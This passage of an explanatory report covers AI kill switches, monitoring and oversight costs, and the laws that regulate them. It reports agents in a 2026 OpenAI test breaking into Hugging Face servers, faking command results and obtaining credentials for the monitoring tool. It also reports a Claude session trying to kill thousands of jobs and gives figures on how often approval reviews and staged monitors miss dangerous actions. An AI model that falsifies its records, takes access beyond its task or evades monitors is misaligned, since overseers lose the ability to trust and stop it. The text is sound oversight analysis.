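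METR's evidence on stopping is limited because its investigation excluded OpenAI's detection and response and everything after 13 July, including the stop on 19 July. OpenAI's report describes no agent resisting that stop. METR's staff also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, some of which were millions of words or word fragments long. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked command results. All the fakes that METR found were small tests, and Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, an agent that can falsify its record for an automatic scorer can also mislead a supervisor who relies on that record.

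### Getting the stop to the machine

On 27 June, the run continued because OpenAI staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts, and staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on software that ends a test when on-call staff do not respond, much as a cart can stop itself after losing its radio signal. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

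The alerts come from monitors that examine the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI says the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had studied the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

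In another incident in September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central halt system, Control Room, which can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

Under OpenAI's targets, an agent could run for up to 30 minutes before the alert, 30 more while staff investigate, and 35 seconds after they order the halt. That is just over an hour, compared with more than 11 days in July. The halt takes about 1 per cent of that time, so speeding it up would help much less than shortening the other two steps. In July, agents took almost 13 hours to get from running their first program on a Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. A stop within an hour could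 have prevented most of that, but it would have come too late to prevent the theft of the first credentials, which took a few minutes once the agents had prepared the attack.

Thirty-five seconds would be slow in a warehouse, where cart B would travel 70 metres in that time. But cutting off a model's output has an advantage over Palisade's script, because an agent can't ignore the order if the model produces nothing more. The halt does not undo earlier actions. A program the agent has already started on another company's computer can keep running, and the responders still have to find it and shut it down.

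No incident so far has tested such a switch against an agent that was trying to defeat it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The events of 19 July show why it would be unwise to assume that they could. Almost three hours before staff began stopping the runs, agents had obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials. An agent pursuing a test score had little reason to use them, but an agent whose plan depended on staying undetected would have had a reason to.

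## What intervention costs and what laws require

ISO/IEC define the *cost of control* as the resources an intervention uses, such as time, space, energy and materials, together with its effects on the surroundings. Even with a stop switch that always works, stopping cart B for five minutes takes a supervisor's time, delays a pallet and blocks an aisle.

ISO/IEC treat the cost of control transfer separately, since a transfer can take time and energy even if the new controller then does nothing. A supervisor may have to walk 40 metres to the cart, turn the key and find out where the pallet was going before touching the joystick. ISO/IEC want transfers to stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and to interrupt both the machine and the controller as little as possible. A failed intervention uses extra time and power.

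### When a stop is worth its cost

If *p* is the probability of harm, *H* its size and *C* the cost of the stop, stopping pays when

p × H > C

Suppose a five-minute stop costs the warehouse £20, and a collision with the shelving would cost £5,000. The supervisor should stop the cart whenever the chance of a collision is above 20/5,000, or 0.4 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent each time, 100 stops cost £2,000 and prevent one collision on average, which saves £5,000. About 99 of the stops will look like mistakes. A manager who judges supervisors by how many of their stops proved necessary will therefore discourage stops that save money.

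The rule assumes that the stop works and does no harm itself. If it prevents the harm only with probability *s*, and has a probability *q* of causing some other harm *D*, stopping pays when

p × s × H > C + q × D

Suppose a stop prevents the collision only half the time and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of blocking a fire exit, at a cost of £1 million. The risk of blocking the exit adds £100 to the expected cost of stopping, and the threshold rises from 0.4 per cent to (20 + 100)/(0.5 × 5,000), or 4.8 per cent.

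Staff can avoid false alarms by investigating first, but the harm may grow while they do. Suppose it grows by *h* per minute, and an investigation of *t* minutes would settle whether anything is wrong. Stopping at once costs *C*. Investigating first costs *p*(*ht* + *C*) on average, because staff then stop the machine only if something is wrong, but have already lost *ht*. Stopping at once is cheaper if

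t > C(1 − p)/(p × h)

Knight Capital lost about $10.2 million a minute. If disconnecting the router would have cost $5 million (an invented figure) and staff thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a serious fault, they should have disconnected it unless they could find out within 29 seconds whether the fault was real. Even at a 10 per cent chance, the limit would have been only 4.4 minutes.

Delay is even worse if the harm compounds, as when an agent uses each stolen password to get more. If the damage doubles every ten minutes, it grows 8-fold in half an hour and 64-fold in an hour. In an interview for Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the computer scientist Mark Nitzberg points out that people may have to decide before they have all the information. OpenAI requires staff to pause a run unless they can clear a severe alert within 30 minutes, which at least limits *t*, whatever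 they believe about *p*.

### Paying once, every time or only after an accident

The moment of intervention determines how the cost grows with use. The prices below are invented, for a cart that makes 100 trips a day on 250 days a year:

| Moment | What the warehouse buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A second scanner | £3,000 once |
| Before each trip | One minute of a supervisor's time, at £15 an hour | £25 a day, or £6,250 a year |
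| During a trip | One five-minute stop a day | £20 a day, or £5,000 a year |
| Afterwards | Repairs to the shelving | £5,000 per collision |

If the scanner made approvals unnecessary, the savings would cover its price in 120 working days. Approval is the only cost that rises with every trip, however safe the trips are. This matters more for software agents, which can take hundreds of actions in the time a cart takes to make one delivery.

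### Approval before an action

A February 2026 study by Anthropic examined approvals in Claude Code, its agent for writing software. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain.News reports that by 750 sessions, this share exceeds 40 per cent and users interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, up from 5 per cent. Experienced users seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in more often during the work, although they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

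Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 per cent, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone don't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

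Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 per cent of commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which fits Bainbridge's observation that people can't keep watching for long when little happens. The testers might have been more careful with their own code, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product with the automated check. But the gap is so large that neither point is likely to reverse the result.

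If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user spends five seconds reading each request, reading 1,000 requests takes 83 minutes. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the user would spend about ten hours reading for each dangerous command caught.

In Anthropic's *auto mode*, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 harmless actions by Anthropic's staff. It also missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully,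 and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

A mistaken block usually delays the agent by only one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the job. But OpenAI's agents also looked for another way when something blocked them in July. Anthropic instructs its agent to find a safer method without getting around the block, and returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

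Users gave more thought to plans than to individual requests, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented and 3 per cent of the requests. Many of those rejections probably concerned taste rather than safety, but asking people to approve one plan instead of 50 commands seems a better use of their attention. The agent would still need a check that its commands stayed within the plan.

### Monitoring while the agent works

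Monitoring costs money even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's monitoring overhead, roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has not revealed what share of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half, monitoring would add 10 per cent to its total computing use.

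OpenAI limits the computation needed for monitoring by working in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more computation. Auto mode works similarly. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and its second stage reasons about the flagged ones. Suppose the quick check uses 1 unit of computation per action and the thorough one uses 20 (these figures are also invented). Checking every harmless action thoroughly would use 20 units per action, while the two stages together would use an average of 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7.

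The saving reduces safety. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of the real overreaching actions, but the full process missed 17 per cent because the second stage cleared some that the first had correctly flagged. An operator who wants fewer misses has to accept about 20 times as many false blocks or pay for a better second stage.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Suppose cart B is moving at 2 metres per second, carrying a tall stack of boxes that will fall if the cart brakes harder than 1 metre per second squared. Its emergency brakes slow it at 2 metres per second squared, so using them would make the stack fall.

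| Category | What the machine does | Cart B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors immediately | Stops in 1 metre, and the boxes fall |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts the power | Stops in 2 metres with its boxes upright |
| 2 | Brakes under control and leaves the power on | Stops in 2 metres, and software can start it again |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and engineers choose between them by assessing the risks. Category 0 is better if a person is 1.5 metres ahead, and category 1 is better if someone is standing beside the boxes. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine can start moving again after a fault. It therefore suits ordinary pauses rather than emergencies.

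Software agents can be stopped in similar ways. Ending an agent's program while it is transferring stock records resembles a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the surrounding software would finish or reverse the transfer before ending the program. Pausing an agent while its passwords still work is a category 2 stop, which is too weak for an emergency if another program could resume the agent or use the passwords.

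In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It examined each workload before resuming it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though OpenAI did not publish the amount.

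The restart therefore took far longer than the halt, much as a chemical plant can shut down in minutes but need days to start again. OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first, since a general stop also interrupts the work that might make it safe to resume. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the halt was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI had committed in advance to pausing once a model reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and by early August it had evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level.

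### What nobody can undo

ISO/IEC warn that a system's surroundings can't always return to their original state, singling out manufacturing and materials processing. A cut sheet of steel, for example, can't be uncut. This limits undoing as a form of control, even though it seems to take the least effort because no one has to act until something goes wrong.

Anthropic rates the severity of harm by coding agents on a scale of 0 to 10, taking into account whether the harm can be reversed. Overwriting a scratch file rates 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. A backup may restore the deleted rows. After a leak, the company can cancel the passwords in the code, but it can't make the code secret again. Auto mode therefore never approves sending code or secrets to outsiders. To do that, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

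Stopping a program can also be irreversible. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to end programs across about 2,000 groups and delete others, which would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. Designers of mass shutdowns should make sure that running programs save their work regularly, because a false alarm will destroy everything since the last save.

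### Two fallbacks that went wrong

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and started its usual response of pulling out of traffic. The taxi dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

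Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but here it was safe only if the software was right about the first crash. Staying put would have blocked a lane for a while, which matters little compared with even a slight chance that someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

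On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo had programmed its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road with their hazard lights on, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

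A backlog can build suddenly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 50, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a car making a new request waits 7.5 minutes. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It later announced an update that would give cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

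Each car behaved cautiously, but the fleet blocked streets that emergency services might have needed. Engineers who test one car at a time won't find this problem, because it appears only when many cars need help for the same reason. A company could have a similar problem if thousands of its software agents all requested approval during one network failure.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, such as screening job applicants or helping to run critical infrastructure, so being powerful does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

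The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The article also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automatic output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

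The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article doesn't set a time limit for a stop to work or for a person to be able to respond. A company could therefore formally comply with a stop button that nobody reaches in time, unless standards or regulators set limits. The requirement that people be able to refuse an output also provides little protection if they approve almost everything, as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

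The EU originally planned to apply Article 14 from 2 August 2026. Its *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety rules, such as lifts. A provider that breaks the requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

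### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no comparable federal law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all or particular users, and shut the system down. The bill covers AI systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year.

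The department would also have to consider a graduated scheme, with steps that match the severity and urgency of the risk. Their effects are easiest to see for a warehouse whose carts depend on such a model:

| Step in the bill | Effect on the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Slow the model or limit access to it | Carts wait longer for routes |
| Disable one capability | Carts still get routes, but the model can't edit stock records |
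| Suspend the model | Carts stand still until it returns |
| Shut the model down | The warehouse needs another planner |
| Switch to a backup or an earlier version | Carts keep running, perhaps on worse routes |

The department could order a company to act after a *covered incident*. The bill defines four kinds: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. Loss of control includes any case in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that would cover a coding agent that skips a safety check to finish its job, so the limits on what the department could order in such a case would depend largely on the requirement that orders be proportionate.

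The department could issue an emergency order only after finding that an incident *has occurred*, whereas the stopping rule requires only a high enough chance of harm. Sabotage and concealment count as incidents, so officials would not always have to wait for deaths or damage. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for a little over 11 days before the alert.

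A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to reply. Silence would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The penalty would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would far exceed the earnings of a company that makes $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in over $20 million a day, so it could pay the fine out of those earnings. The government could also take such a company to court, which may be the more effective threat.

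The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach. But the bill's definition of an incident excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the testing ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but rewriting the exclusion would be safer.

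The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to lead their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before new members take office in January. In the Senate, John Kennedy asked on 16 September to pass a separate bill, his AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026).

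In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that a kill switch would not fix the problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. Their concern about infrastructure is reasonable, because anyone who gained control of the switch could shut down every service that depends on the model. The bill requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but only when it writes the rules.

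Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it unclear who would trigger the kill switches lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified. The Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would trigger a shutdown, but its broad definition of loss of control leaves it largely unclear when one would be justified. The research engineer Dylan Baker told Hall that the idea of a single switch oversimplifies a web of connected technologies. The German broadcaster DW points out that even with the law, the government would depend on private companies to cooperate.

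### Who pays for a stop

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is probably technically trivial, but that companies lack incentives to use one because a shutdown has operational and competitive costs. For example, suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of doing £1 million of damage, and stopping it costs its owner £20,000. The expected damage is £50,000, so under the stopping rule someone should stop it. But if the owner would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is £5,000, and it saves money by letting the agent run.

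Fines and liability make the owner of a system pay for more of the damage it causes, but they don't stop an owner that pauses its work from losing ground to rivals that continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that during OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom expected market pressure to affect how long OpenAI's effort would last, according to The Next Web. OpenAI pays for the monitoring itself instead of charging customers, which gives it a reason to monitor as little as it safely can.

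The opposite problem arises when whoever orders a stop doesn't pay for it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models after a report that users could get around one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). US customers lost access because Anthropic had no way to cut off only foreign users. The Kill Switch Act would provide no compensation for a mistaken order, so officials would also have little financial reason to be careful.

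Inside a company, the person responsible for stopping a system faces a smaller version of the same problem. When a supervisor stops a cart to prevent a collision, people see only the delay. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch has "no prayer" without the right policies. Such a policy could specify in advance when staff must stop a system and could protect them from blame for false alarms.

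Companies can also make stops cheaper, for example by keeping an earlier version of the model ready to take over, as the bill suggests. If the warehouse keeps an old route planner running, and switching cart B to it costs £2 instead of £20, the supervisor can act on a 0.04 per cent chance of a collision instead of 0.4 per cent.
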